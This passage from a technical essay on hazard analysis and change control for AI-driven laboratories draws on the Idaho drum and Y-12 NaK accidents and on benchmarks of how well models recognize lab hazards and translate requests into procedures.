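The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, makes the questions more systematic. Chemical engineers developed it in the 1960s for large plants. The team divides the process into parts and states what each part should do, for example "hold the ethanol at 78 °C for ten minutes". It then combines each property of that part, such as temperature, time or composition, with a set of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, other than, early, late. "More temperature" prompts the team to consider a boil-over, and "other than" applied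 to composition prompts the question about ether, even if nobody had thought of it. For each believable deviation, the team traces causes and consequences and checks the safeguards. This takes a lot of work, because six properties and seven guide words already make 42 combinations for one part of one process. A language model could draft the analysis in minutes, which seems a good use for one, provided that a chemist reads it.

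System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. Equipment can work perfectly while a controller gives it the wrong command. An AI agent is a controller, so the method suits it well. The analyst works in four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a burn or a fire, and the conditions that could lead to them.
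2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what sends each command and what information comes back.
3. Take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. It could cause harm if the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong conditions, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. Work out why the controller might do that. It may have a false belief about the process, a sensor may be missing, or the equipment may not carry out a correct command.

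The command "heat to 78 °C" is part of the plan when the flask contains ethanol, but it could start a fire if the flask contains ether, even when the hotplate works correctly. The analyst would therefore require the agent to confirm the solvent before heating, and would then ask how the agent might misidentify it, perhaps by reading a label left over from the previous day's run.

### Four drums in Idaho

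In 2018 the contractor Fluor Idaho was repackaging old radioactive waste at the Idaho National Laboratory site, in a fabric-covered building called Accelerated Retrieval Project V (ARP V). Much of the waste came from Rocky Flats, a former nuclear weapons plant near Denver. Earlier crews had buried it in Idaho, then dug some of it up in the 1970s and stored it. To prepare the waste for WIPP, the crew emptied each old drum onto a steel table and spread out the contents with an excavator. They removed prohibited items, mixed in absorbent if they found liquid, and packed the waste into new drums.

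On 11 April the crew left the day's drums in an airlock and went home. A fire alarm sounded at about 10:35 p.m. Firefighters found one drum with its lid off, at 190 °F (88 °C) and getting hotter, and said the contents looked like boiling sand. A powder for metal fires had no effect, so they stirred the waste with a shovel to reach the hot spots, which also let in air. The last firefighter left the building at 12:05 a.m., and the lid blew off another drum 19 minutes later.

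Workers went back in on 19 April and found that four drums had thrown off their lids, according to a Department of Energy notice (2019). The waste had spread through a normally uncontaminated work area. The Department of Energy's *Investigation into Cause of April 11 Drum Event at INL Site Concludes* (2018) reported no injuries and no release to the environment. The lack of injuries was partly luck, because operators had handled the same drums on the afternoon of the event.

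The heat came from depleted uranium metal in one old drum, number 10595963, as Arbon, Groenewold and Sprenger (2018), in *Technical Analysis of Drum Lid Ejections-ARP V*, concluded from tests at two independent laboratories. When the crew opened the drum and exposed the metal to air, it began to oxidize:

U + O₂ → UO₂

This reaction can start slowly and speed up as the metal warms. Humid air also speeds it up, and its rate depends on the size of the pieces. The drum's contents weighed about 167 kilograms, and a radiation measurement had indicated that 11.9 kilograms of that was depleted uranium. If all of the uranium had been metal and had oxidized completely, it would have released about 54 megajoules, enough to heat 160 kilograms of water from room temperature to boiling.

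The waste also contained beryllium carbide, which reacts with water to produce methane:

Be₂C + 4 H₂O → 2 Be(OH)₂ + CH₄

One gram of the carbide can produce about 0.8 litres of gas at room temperature, and heat from the uranium sped up the reaction. The drums had vents, but these were specified only for hydrogen. Pressure rose past the 25 pounds per square inch needed to throw off a lid. The methane did not ignite inside the drums, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *INL Flammable Gas Hazards* (2023).

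One old drum could affect four new ones because the crew worked on two old drums at a time and did not clean the table between them. Nobody saw sparks, smoke or a glow during packing. The first lid came off 7 hours and 44 minutes after the crew closed it.

### What the staff assumed about the waste

The people who accepted drum 10595963 had most of the facts they needed. In e-mails on 2 April, nine days before the event, staff described the contents as finely divided material that looked like floor sweepings. They knew it came from Building 444 at Rocky Flats, where workers had made parts from depleted uranium and beryllium, and they had the figure of 11.9 kilograms. The next day, managers at ARP V decided to take the drum and make sure it came out as sludge. The Idaho Cleanup Project's *Formal Cause Analysis for the ARP V (WMF-1617) Drum Event* (2018) explains how this decision could seem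 reasonable.

The staff sorted waste by code, and most codes ARP V had handled stood for one kind of waste from one known source. This drum's code, SD-176, was a catch-all for solids of undocumented origin that crews had dug up before 1980. Its official name included "homogeneous solids", which described how the waste in each drum looked, but many people thought it meant that the drums were all alike.

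In December 2015, DOE told the contractor to process only one waste code at a time, to keep incompatible chemicals apart. The rule was sensible for waste from a single source, but the drums under SD-176 were grouped only because their paperwork was missing, so the rule allowed the crew to mix unrelated waste.

A separate chemical compatibility evaluation should have exposed the problem. In its November 2015 edition, the entry for SD-176 was "TBD" (to be determined), and the entry for its reactivity group was "N/A". The crew began processing the waste four months later anyway. The facility's permit stated that no issues of ignitability or reactivity had been identified, and in December 2017 someone added a note to the waste-handling procedure saying that incoming waste had been evaluated under the same compatibility evaluation. Over time, the facility had come to treat missing information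 as evidence of safety. Software can make this mistake faster, because many programs treat an empty field as zero or "no". A laboratory that uses agents should make a blank hazard entry stop the work.

Staff also had too narrow an idea of which uranium was dangerous. When investigators asked about pyrophoric material, which can ignite spontaneously in air, almost everyone they interviewed mentioned only "roaster oxides", which came from a furnace where Rocky Flats had burned uranium scrap. One specialist who measured the drums did not know that his procedure required him to look for other pyrophoric material, and said he would need criteria to do so. The investigators did not consider the uranium in this drum strictly pyrophoric, because it heated up over hours instead of bursting into flame. A check that used the strict definition might also have missed it.

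There had been several warnings:

- In June 1970 a drum from Building 444 smouldered at the same Idaho site. A 2005 history described the fire, and later summaries of the waste cited that history but left out the details.
- In 2015 staff found drums with high levels of methane. A team from Los Alamos could not find the source, and the contractor set those drums aside.
- In December 2017 uranium that was not roaster oxide caught fire in another building on the site. Staff then searched for drums with more than 5 kilograms of uranium-238 and found 693, including drum 10595963. They took no further action on it because its code was not on the list that the review covered.

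The search after the 2017 fire is the most frustrating of these because it identified the right drum by a physical property, and then a filter based on paperwork excluded that drum. An agent that screens materials by category could easily make the same mistake.

The contractor's investigators named two root causes. Management had failed to understand and control waste of undocumented origin, and it had let the safety culture weaken over several years, partly under pressure to meet a cleanup agreement with the state of Idaho. An earlier contractor had also contributed by cutting the group that researched the history of the waste from about 30 people to about two. The investigators classed four-fifths of the human-performance factors as knowledge-based errors. This roughly means that people lacked the understanding the decision needed, so following rules more carefully would not have prevented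 most of these errors.

### Could a better analysis have found it?

A job hazard analysis of "tip the waste onto the table" would probably have listed contamination, liquids and fire, since the crew already had controls for all of them. It would have included bare uranium metal only if somebody knew the waste might contain it. HAZOP has a better chance of finding that hazard, because the team must apply "other than" to composition and ask what else could be in an SD-176 drum. The guide word "late" would also prompt them to ask about timing. The crew watched the table with a thermal camera and kept waste there if it was above 125 °F (52 °C), but this reaction became violent hours after the waste left the table.

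An analyst using STPA would examine the command to close the drum. Closing it is unsafe if the waste is still reacting, and the crew received no information about the waste's temperature once the drum was closed. The analyst would also find that people at ARP V, after safely processing about 9,000 drums, gave the command in the false belief that any problem would show up immediately on the table.

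These methods cannot supply facts that analysts lack, and the analysts could not fairly be expected to guess everything. No existing account of the waste had described the slow oxidation of this kind of uranium or the methane from beryllium carbide. But published experiments reviewed by the Idaho Cleanup Project investigators had shown that uranium could oxidize over an extended period. A proper evaluation might have missed the carbide, but it should have flagged the 11.9 kilograms of finely divided uranium.

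According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's summary, the recommended fixes included raking reactive waste by remote control, holding it for 24 hours and monitoring its temperature before packing. These steps can be carried out without identifying every chemical. A 24-hour hold would probably have caught the Idaho reaction, which took 5 to 12 hours, but not the one in drum 68660, which burst 70 days after packing. Someone therefore still has to work out how slowly a mixture might react.

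Workers can also remain unprotected after an analysis identifies a hazard. In December 2017 the contractor trained staff on a list of chemicals that SD-176 might contain, but the training included no actions for them to take. The hazard analysis for the site's fire procedure called for someone to tell the fire chief what materials were burning, but the procedure omitted that step.

### How well AI models recognize laboratory hazards

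A model that drafts or checks a hazard analysis must be able to recognize hazards. LabSafety Bench, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024 and later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tests this with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. The scenarios are the basis for 3,128 open-ended tasks in which a model has to identify hazards or predict the results of an action. None of the 19 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 70% on identifying hazards.

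In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) used cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists to record 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Each task has one of four safety levels. The robot may proceed alone at the lowest level and must check or correct itself at the next. It must stop and alert someone if the hazard is moderate, and refuse the task if it is severe.

The team gave 33 models two tests. In the first, the models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about what they saw. In the second, they had to list the unsafe factors in a scene, name the kind of hazard and write a plan, and the team combined the results into a safety score. People with relevant training took the same tests.

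| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score (%) | High-risk tasks underestimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

Of these models, o3 did best on multiple choice but underestimated the risk of nearly half of the high-risk tasks. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 tied on multiple choice but were almost ten points apart on safety. A laboratory would therefore learn little about how an agent handles danger from its multiple-choice score.

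The safety score is also flawed because it averages quite different measures and marks a model down for naming hazards that the annotators did not list, some of which may be real. GPT-4o judged part of it and was lenient. It gave its own plans 78.4% for feasibility, but only 32.9% of them matched what the experts had written. GPT-5.2 helped generate the tasks, which may have raised its score. Still, trained people lost only about five points between the two tests, so the format alone does not explain the models' much larger drop.

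Some of the failures have practical remedies. The models tended to overlook transparent glassware, and they did better with sharper images and close-up views from the wrist cameras. Removing the explicit safety standards from their instructions made their safety results much worse. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in December 2026. The gap between results on the two kinds of test is still a good reason to run both.

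Even a perfect score would leave much of what makes an agent safe untested. A model that is asked about hazards knows there may be one, whereas an agent in the middle of a job has to think of asking. The models in LABSHIELD wrote plans but did not carry them out, so they never had to notice that a pump had failed to respond or, an hour later, that a flask was warming. The scenes also contained evidence of the hazard, whereas in Idaho the waste looked like grey sludge and the useful evidence was in a measurement and a few e-mails. A more relevant test would be to give an agent a drum record with "TBD" in the compatibility field and see whether it goes ahead.

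### A worked example: spilled nitrate solution

Suppose half a litre of sodium nitrate solution has spilled into a tray in a fume hood, and a researcher asks an agent with a robot arm to absorb it. The solution contains a little nitric acid. Several absorbents are within reach, including paper towels.

Paper that has soaked up nitrate solution is mostly harmless while wet, but it burns fiercely once dry, and people have long used it as a fuse. If the solution contains two moles of sodium nitrate per litre, the spill will leave 85 grams of solid nitrate when it dries, enough to burn about 34 grams of paper, or roughly a dozen towels, without any oxygen from the air.

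An STPA-style analysis takes the agent's possible actions and asks when each would be unsafe:

| Unsafe action | Facts the agent needs | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Uses paper, wheat litter or another organic absorbent | What the absorbent is made of, from the supplier's data sheet | Stock the station only with a mineral absorbent that a chemist has approved |
| Adds a neutralizer that reacts with the nitrate or releases heat quickly | The acid, its concentration and the neutralizer's ingredients | Keep neutralizers out of the robot's reach and leave this step to a chemist |
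| Starts before it knows what else is in the tray | A record of every container in the hood, and whether any has leaked | Stop and call a person if a label or record is missing |
| Waits too long, so that the liquid spreads or dries | When the spill happened, and what is nearby | Use a tray that can hold the whole volume, cut power to nearby heaters and sound an alarm |
| Stops too soon and leaves liquid behind | The volume spilled and the volume absorbed | Weigh the tray before and after, then have a person inspect it |
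| Puts the used absorbent in a bin with solvent or paper, or seals it in an airtight container | What the bin already holds, and whether the mixture could give off gas | Provide a labelled, vented container for this waste only, and monitor its temperature for a period that a chemist sets |

The request to "absorb the spill" contains almost none of these facts. A camera could supply a few, such as the position of the tray, but it can't distinguish nitrate solution from water. The agent would need to check the inventory and the data sheets, and probably to talk with the researcher. If it can't get this information, it should raise the alarm and leave the liquid in the tray, where it will do little harm for a few minutes.

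Several of the controls work even if the agent reasons badly. For example, the agent can't choose paper towels if there are none at the station. But the hazard analysis has to come first, because somebody must recognize that towels are a hazard before removing them.

### Who writes the analysis when the agent chooses the steps

A chemist who plans a fixed procedure can analyse every step in advance. An agent chooses steps at run time, and having a chemist analyse each one would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. It is more practical for the chemist to analyse a range of work beforehand, by deciding which substances, amounts, temperatures and combinations the agent may use and considering the worst case within those limits. The agent can then choose any step within the limits, and any step outside them needs a new analysis.

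Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), a team centred on the University of Toronto, built a similar system for measurements, described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. They gave an agent access to an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. The agent drafted limits on the method, the volume and number of injections, and the samples it could use. An expert approved the limits once, and software checked every later request. Over one period of more than eight hours without a message from a researcher, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

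Those limits cover measurement and would not reveal that two chemicals were dangerous together. Finding that out depended on an earlier step, when experimental chemists reviewed the agent's design for reactions between an organic compound and several oxidizers. Each reaction was only 0.2 millilitres, so a mistake would probably have been minor. The same combinations at a thousand times the volume would need a new analysis, because a larger mixture loses heat more slowly.

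The approved limits could also be changed without formal approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for measurements of every sample and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the record. Ten extra injections are harmless, but someone could have raised a temperature the same way.

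An agent can reasonably write the first draft of a hazard analysis. It can search the literature quickly and work through all 42 combinations in a HAZOP table, which is tedious for a person. But a named person who understands the chemistry should approve the range, and the agent should not be able to widen it. The approver also needs to see the questions the agent could not answer, because a gap can be harder to notice in a fluent draft than in a form marked "TBD".

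A chemical-safety agent such as El Agente Seguro could review another agent's proposals between human checks, but its usefulness would depend heavily on the information it received. A reviewer given only the code SD-176 and the word "sludge" would have had little reason to object to drum 10595963, but one given the uranium measurement, the building number and the description of floor sweepings would have had a good chance of objecting. The reviewer should therefore get the raw records and data sheets. It should preferably also run on a different model from the first agent, so that it is less likely to miss the same hazards. Letting it block a step or request human review would be safer than letting its approval replace a chemist's.

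Before relying on such a reviewer, a laboratory could test it on a mix of ordinary safe work and past failures with the outcomes removed. The laboratory should count false alarms as well as misses, because staff will start to ignore a reviewer that objects to everything. A high rejection rate also does not show good judgment. Interviews after the Idaho event indicated that managers at ARP V had been turning away about half the drums proposed to them, and they still accepted this one.

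## When a small substitution creates a new hazard

A hazard analysis describes the work as planned, but laboratory plans change constantly. A supplier runs out of stock, a pump breaks, or a result suggests a better temperature. Under change control, a change to a procedure, material or device must pass a review before anyone uses it. Most changes that reach this review are harmless, and a hazardous one may look just like the rest.

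### Replacements, substitutions and deviations

A like-for-like replacement has the same specification as the item it replaces, as when the chemist purifying her compound finishes a bottle of ethanol and opens another of the same grade. A substitution uses a different item to do the same job, as when she uses isopropanol because the ethanol has run out. A deviation is a departure from the approved procedure or its limits. It may involve no new item, as when she heats the flask for an hour instead of ten minutes.

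People often assume a substitute is equivalent to the original because it performs one function equally well, but it can still differ greatly in another. Zeolite clay and wheat litter both soak up liquid, but the absorbent in drum 68660 also had to sit beside nitrate salts for years without reacting, which only the clay could do.

It is easy to leave a function like this out of a specification, because a purchaser can see that a litter absorbs liquid but not that it won't burn. A replacement should therefore count as like-for-like only if it matches the original in every property that the hazard analysis relies on, which means the analysis must list those properties, including the mundane ones.

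### The unreviewed safety question process

Nuclear facilities have the most formal change control. Under 10 CFR 830, the nuclear safety regulation, a contractor must check whether a change raises an unreviewed safety question (USQ), meaning that it may fall outside the facility's approved safety basis. The process applies to changes, even temporary ones, to the facility or procedures described in the safety analysis, to any test or experiment the analysis does not describe, and to a discovery that the analysis may be wrong or incomplete.

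Contractor staff first screen the change by asking whether it affects anything in the safety analysis. They can screen out an exact replacement part or a corrected spelling mistake, which then gets no further review under this process. Screening saves a lot of work, but it depends on somebody recognizing which changes are trivial. Changing "inorganic" to "organic" removes only two letters, so it could be mistaken for a spelling correction.

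A trained evaluator takes the changes that remain and answers a set of questions about each:

- Could the change make an accident that the safety analysis covers more likely, or its consequences worse?
- Could it do the same for a malfunction of equipment important to safety?
- Could it create a type of accident or malfunction that the analysis does not cover?
- Could it reduce a margin of safety?

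DOE's guidance has traditionally split these into seven questions, asking about likelihood and consequences separately, and about accidents and malfunctions separately. A single yes makes the change a USQ, which means that the contractor needs DOE's approval to go ahead, not that the change has been found dangerous. If every answer is no, the contractor can approve the change itself, and DOE learns of the decision in an annual summary.

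Los Alamos evaluated the revised glovebox procedure, including the organic absorbent, in 2012 and passed it. An evaluator could honestly reach that result by describing the change as "crews will use a different absorbent", since a new absorbent doesn't obviously make a known accident more likely or create a new type of accident. But if the evaluator wrote "crews will mix fuel into an oxidizer and seal it in a drum", the answer to the third question would plainly be yes. The result depends on how the evaluator describes the change and how much chemistry they know.

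The process also covers only the facility making the change. An evaluator compares the change with that facility's safety basis, but drum 68660 burst at another facility, run by a different contractor.

An evaluation can also depend heavily on one assumption. In February 2000, staff at the Y-12 Plant, a nuclear weapons site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, worried that an old solvent, dibutyl carbitol, might have formed organic peroxides, which can explode. The contractor concluded that this was not an unreviewed safety question. Gubanc and Moyle (2000), in *Activity Report for Week Ending February 25, 2000*, reported that the literature and calculations supported this conclusion. However, the conclusion relied on an untested assumption that the peroxides would stay dissolved in the solvent. If they separated out, an explosion was a real possibility. Gubanc and Moyle, who represented the Defense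 Nuclear Facilities Safety Board at the site, had good reason to be wary, because a chemical explosion at the same plant had injured 11 workers eleven weeks earlier.

### Mineral oil on spilled metal

One of Y-12's furnaces melted depleted uranium with niobium to make an alloy for weapons parts. A liquid metal called NaK, which is 78% potassium and 22% sodium, cooled the furnace's crucible. NaK reacts violently with water and can catch fire in air.

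On 1 December 1999 a crew began replacing the crucible, a job the plant had last done in 1993. The procedure was new, and someone had accidentally deleted the step that opened a valve to drain the NaK piping. The crew saw that the level in a tank was four inches off, but they repeated some steps instead of finding out why. When a pipefitter disconnected a hose, NaK under pressure sprayed into the furnace. Staff estimated the spill at 3 to 10 gallons (11 to 38 litres).

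The metal was hot, and the spray exposed a lot of it to air at once. Manufacturers use a similar process to make potassium superoxide deliberately:

4 K + O₂ → 2 K₂O

2 K₂O + 3 O₂ → 4 KO₂

Superoxide is a yellow solid and a strong oxidizer, so it can burn oil much as nitrate burns wheat. If CH₂ stands for the repeating unit of mineral oil, the complete reaction would be roughly:

2 KO₂ + CH₂ → K₂CO₃ + H₂O

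The mixture in drum 68660 took 70 days to reach thermal runaway, but a mixture of superoxide and oil can explode as soon as something strikes it. Pound for pound, superoxide and oil release a little less than half as much energy as TNT.

Y-12 staff had used mineral oil to keep air away from NaK since 1969. On 3 December a process engineer noticed yellow material in the furnace and suspected superoxide. He told workers to spray it with mineral oil to prevent further oxidation, and the spill flashed, popped and smoked. They sprayed the rest of the furnace three days later.

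Meanwhile a planning group, which included safety staff, wrote a recovery plan under which workers would spray the spill with oil and break up whatever they could not vacuum out. The group did no job hazard analysis, and nobody outside it reviewed the plan. On the morning of 8 December, the engineer and an industrial hygienist reminded each other that superoxide could explode. About ten minutes later, after a colleague had sprayed more oil, the crust exploded while an operator was breaking it with a steel rod.

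Three of the 11 injured workers needed to stay in hospital. The operator, who had been leaning over the furnace, had third-degree burns on about 17% of his body and needed skin grafts. Others had burns, bronchitis or damaged hearing. None of the team wore a suit designed for NaK or even flame-retardant coveralls.

DOE published its findings in February 2000 in a report that the National Chemical Safety Program lists as *Multiple Injury Incident Resulting from the Sodium-Potassium Explosion*. The investigation board concluded that the rod had struck a shock-sensitive mixture of superoxide and oil, and thought a few hundred grams of superoxide might have been enough to cause the explosion.

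The planners were following the plant's custom of using oil, which went back to an undocumented analysis by one of its specialists. But handbooks had warned about superoxide and oil since the 1950s, and the NaK supplier told customers in its safety data sheet not to add organic material if they suspected yellow superoxide. The recommended cover for a spill was dry soda ash or a powder made for metal fires. Soda ash keeps air off the metal, as mineral oil does, but can't burn.

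The information was also available inside the plant. In 1997, the department responsible for the furnace building's safety documents had described the same explosive reaction while evaluating NaK stored elsewhere at Y-12, but the building's own documents still covered only the reaction with water. Two days after the explosion, staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1999) noted that superoxide could decompose violently on contact with hydrocarbons, and that workers had used mineral oil in the furnace.

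The Y-12 accident is harder to guard against than the one at Los Alamos because the oil was the usual material. Part of the metal had become superoxide, but reviewers looking only for new materials would have found none. The workers had used oil for so long without a serious injury that the board was unsure what would have prompted them to stop and ask for advice. An 85-gallon spill in the 1980s had produced what one employee remembered as "a couple of fireballs you could have sold tickets to", but the practice continued.

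Change control therefore has to cover unexpected observations as well as new items. The yellow crust should have prompted the planners to recheck the data sheet. An agent that plans by looking up earlier procedures would be at particular risk here, because at Y-12 it would have found 30 years of procedures that used mineral oil.

### Errors in translating a request into a procedure

Staff at Los Alamos introduced the wrong absorbent when they turned technical advice into a glovebox procedure. AI agents now do this kind of translation at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another DOE laboratory, in Washington State. Gihan Panapitiya and colleagues built a system at PNNL that turns a chemist's plain-language request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses liquids and solids into vials.

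*AutoLabs* (2025) measured how often the translation goes wrong. The team wrote correct procedures for five experiments by hand, then ran 20 versions of the system ten times each without human help. One score, F1, measured whether the procedure had the right steps. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the system omits steps or adds unnecessary ones. A second score measured the typical error in the amount of each chemical in each vial, as a fraction of the range of correct amounts.

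The best version for steps had an average F1 of 0.87, and the best for amounts had an average error of 0.03, or 3% of the range. Versions that used GPT-4o made far larger errors in amounts than versions that used o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers. In one set of syntheses, a single agent's average error was 0.25 with GPT-4o and 0.10 with o3-mini. Both models are old by December 2026 standards, so current ones would probably do better. But an average can hide a single large mistake, so this section also examines two of the mistakes the team traced.

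In one experiment, the request called for small amounts of ethylene carbonate, supplied as a 1% solution. The GPT-4o agents treated the solution as the pure substance. Suppose a vial should hold 500 microlitres with 0.2% ethylene carbonate. It needs 1 microlitre of the substance, or 100 microlitres of the solution. An agent that treats the solution as pure would add only 1 microlitre of it, a hundredth of the amount needed.

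In another experiment, an agent had to work out the concentration of a 28% ammonia solution. It had a calculator for this, but it entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" and got the wrong answer. Both times the agent kept the name of the chemical but dropped the qualifier, much as the Los Alamos revision dropped the word "clay".

AutoLabs checks each procedure before sending it to the robot. In a guided check, the model works through specific points, such as whether the units are consistent and the vials are on the right plate. In an unguided check, a reasoning model reviews the request, the conversation and the whole procedure up to five times, looking for anything wrong. Guided checks mainly improved the procedure's steps. Unguided checks reduced errors in amounts by 37% in the single-agent version without reasoning and by more than half in the others, although using a reasoning model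 for the checks probably accounts for some of the reduction.

These checks mostly test whether a procedure fits the request and the robot. The closest they come to testing how the chemicals might react with one another is a guided check on whether the solvents suit the reaction. If a chemist asked for wheat litter by mistake, a faithful translation of that request would probably pass.

Review by an engineer who knew the robot well improved most of the results, but the engineer overlooked missing stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and an unnecessary delay. When non-experts answered the agent's questions, the procedures for the simpler experiments were less accurate than those the system produced alone. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments.

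The team also tried giving the agent procedures from similar past experiments. Rock-Torcivia reports that this helped one version of the agent on nearly every experiment but made another worse, because the retrieved text sometimes contained irrelevant or conflicting instructions. Using the language model less was a more reliable improvement. The team found that ordinary rule-based code converted the finished steps into the robot's file format without errors.

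### Agents that substitute by design

Some laboratory software makes substitutions on purpose. Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, was an early tester of Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard. A scientist using its software can write "spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes" without naming a centrifuge. The software finds a compatible one on the network and converts the setting for that machine, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the trials by the technology company noze.

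The conversion matters because two centrifuges running at the same speed can exert different forces on a sample. The force, as a multiple of gravity, is about 0.00001118 × r × N², where r is the distance from the axis in centimetres and N is the speed in revolutions per minute. At 15,000 rpm, the force is about 20,000 times gravity on a tube 8 centimetres from the axis and about 25,000 times gravity on one at 10 centimetres. The larger machine could crack a tube that is safe in the smaller one. A laboratory would also want "compatible" to mean that the tube is rated for the force and, if the sample is infectious or radioactive, that the rotor has a sealed lid.

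Even two wells on the same plate may not be equivalent. Tetsuwan measured 9,143 dispenses to learn how precisely its equipment handled liquids, and found that about a third of the variation came from evaporation near the plate's edge, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an elmerdata.ai blog post about the trials. The post also reports that when a camera detected bubbles in a tube, the software prompted a person to carry the plate to a centrifuge and back. That errand gave the person a chance to object, whether or not anyone intended it as a review.

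Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave their agent more freedom. It ran a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras to measure how an effect changes with dose. The researchers first tested whether the system would go ahead despite six deliberate faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. Both noze and elmerdata.ai report that it blocked the experiment in all six cases before any device moved.

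This is encouraging, but the test was small. A system that missed one fault in ten would still block all six about half the time. The faults also concerned only whether the equipment was ready, so the test didn't check whether the agent would make a bad change to the experiment.

The signal saturated at the highest concentration, 200 micrograms per millilitre, so a higher dose no longer gave a higher reading, and the resulting curve fitted the data poorly. The agent then discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and ran the experiment again on a fresh plate. It accepted the second curve without asking anyone.

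The researchers had designed the agent to do this, and a human expert would probably have made the same choice. The sample was only a dye standing in for a drug. But in a serial dilution each dose is made by diluting the one before, so changing the top concentration changes the whole series. elmerdata.ai argues that the agent was using three separate powers: to judge a measurement, to use up a plate and to alter the experiment. A laboratory could reasonably allow the first two but not the third, and might allow only the first if it were working with a patient's only blood sample.

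### A rule for sorting an agent's changes

In another trial of the hardware standard, at the quantum computing company QuEra, experiments sometimes sat idle overnight because the agent was waiting for approval and nobody was there to give it. A laboratory therefore needs to decide in advance which changes an agent may make freely, which it must log, and which someone must review first.

A person should review a change before use if any of these is true:

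- It brings in a material, device or container that nobody has approved for that particular function.
- It goes beyond a limit in the hazard analysis.
- Something looks different from what the analysis predicted, or a fact that the analysis needs is missing.
- It alters a safety control, or the software or model that makes decisions.
- It uses up something that the laboratory can't replace.

If none of these applies but the change could affect the result, the agent may proceed, logging what it changed and why. The agent may make a change without restriction if the new item matches the old one in every property that the hazard analysis lists and the result would be the same.

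Retries need their own limit, because repeating a step can look harmless and still make things worse. At the biotechnology company Genentech, after bubbles caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. One logged retry seems reasonable, but a second failure should count as something the analysis did not predict.

Recovering from a misplaced item raises a similar problem. Automata (2026), which makes laboratory automation software, describes a system that uses Claude to work out how to recover when a rack is in the wrong slot, then replans the run without the operator. This is useful if the rack is the right one, but if the robot has found a different rack, moving it to the expected slot removes the visible sign of the error.

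| Change | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new bag of the same approved zeolite | Free | It matches in every listed property |
| Uses another centrifuge approved for this sample and tube | Logged | The hazard is the same, but results may differ slightly |
| Uses an unlisted centrifuge that it found on the network | Reviewed | Nobody has checked the force, tube rating or lid |
| Discards a plate of dye and halves the top concentration | Logged | The dose is lower and the dye and plates are replaceable, but the dose series changes |
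| Does the same with a patient's only blood sample | Reviewed | The laboratory can't replace the sample |
| Moves a rack from the wrong slot to the right one | Logged if its barcode matches, otherwise reviewed | The rack's identity is a fact the analysis needs |
| Replaces zeolite with wheat litter | Reviewed | Nobody has approved wheat for use with nitrates |
| Sprays the usual mineral oil on a spill that has turned yellow | Reviewed | The oil is familiar, but the spill has changed |

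The agent should not decide which substitutions are equivalent. An agent that has just chosen wheat litter because it absorbs liquid is likely to call it equivalent, and may argue this persuasively. Ordinary software can compare each command with the approved list and limits, and hold anything that doesn't match. It should compare against the approved procedure, never the previous run, because small changes accumulate. Ten successive increases of 10% multiply a quantity by about 2.6.

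The rule is least effective when nobody realises they are making a change. The AutoLabs agent left out the 28% concentration for ammonia rather than deliberately substituting something else. Software could catch some of these errors by requiring a concentration for every solution and stopping if the field is blank, but it would miss a wrong number that looked plausible. Noticing a yellow crust is harder still, because it requires a camera and a person or model that can interpret the colour.

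A new version of the model behind the agent should always go to review, even if every chemical and instrument stays the same, because software changes have injured people before. In May 2019, someone changed an automated factory vehicle's software so that it treated a previously excluded area as free. The vehicle put down a pallet of tiles where a woman was working and pinned her against another pallet, fracturing her hip, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*.

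A better model can also introduce new problems. When the PNNL team used o3-mini throughout AutoLabs, errors in amounts fell sharply. But these versions were more likely than those mixing the two models to split the addition of water into unnecessary steps, despite explicit instructions not to. In those experiments the extra steps were only inefficient, but with concentrated sulphuric acid, adding water at the wrong point could make the mixture boil and spatter. The two models were therefore not interchangeable for writing procedures, even though one was clearly better at arithmetic.

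To review a new version, a laboratory could give the old and new models the same tasks, including past failures, and compare the commands they produce. Someone should read the dangerous cases one by one, because a higher average score could hide a new mistake in one of them. If a nuclear facility's safety analysis covers the agent, the new version should also go through the USQ process, and the screener should not accept it as an exact replacement.

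All of this assumes the laboratory knows when the model has changed. If the model runs on a developer's servers, the developer may be able to update it without changing its name. The laboratory should ask for a fixed version, record its identifier with every run, and have the control software stop if the identifier changes.

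## Work authorization: who permits an agent to do what

Work authorization is formal permission to do a defined task under defined conditions and controls. Change control decides whether a new material or setting is acceptable, but someone still has to permit the work in a particular place, with the equipment in its condition that day. In the ISM cycle, authorization comes just before the work starts, when the people in charge confirm that everything is ready.

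Authorization is permission to do a particular job, and it covers only what somebody reviewed. It is easily confused with access, competence or approval of a scientific goal. A chemist may have a key to the laboratory, the training to heat ethanol well, and a group leader who agrees that a purer compound is worth having. She still needs permission to heat ethanol in that laboratory. Her group leader may have approved the goal without asking which hotplate she would use or who else would be working in the hood.

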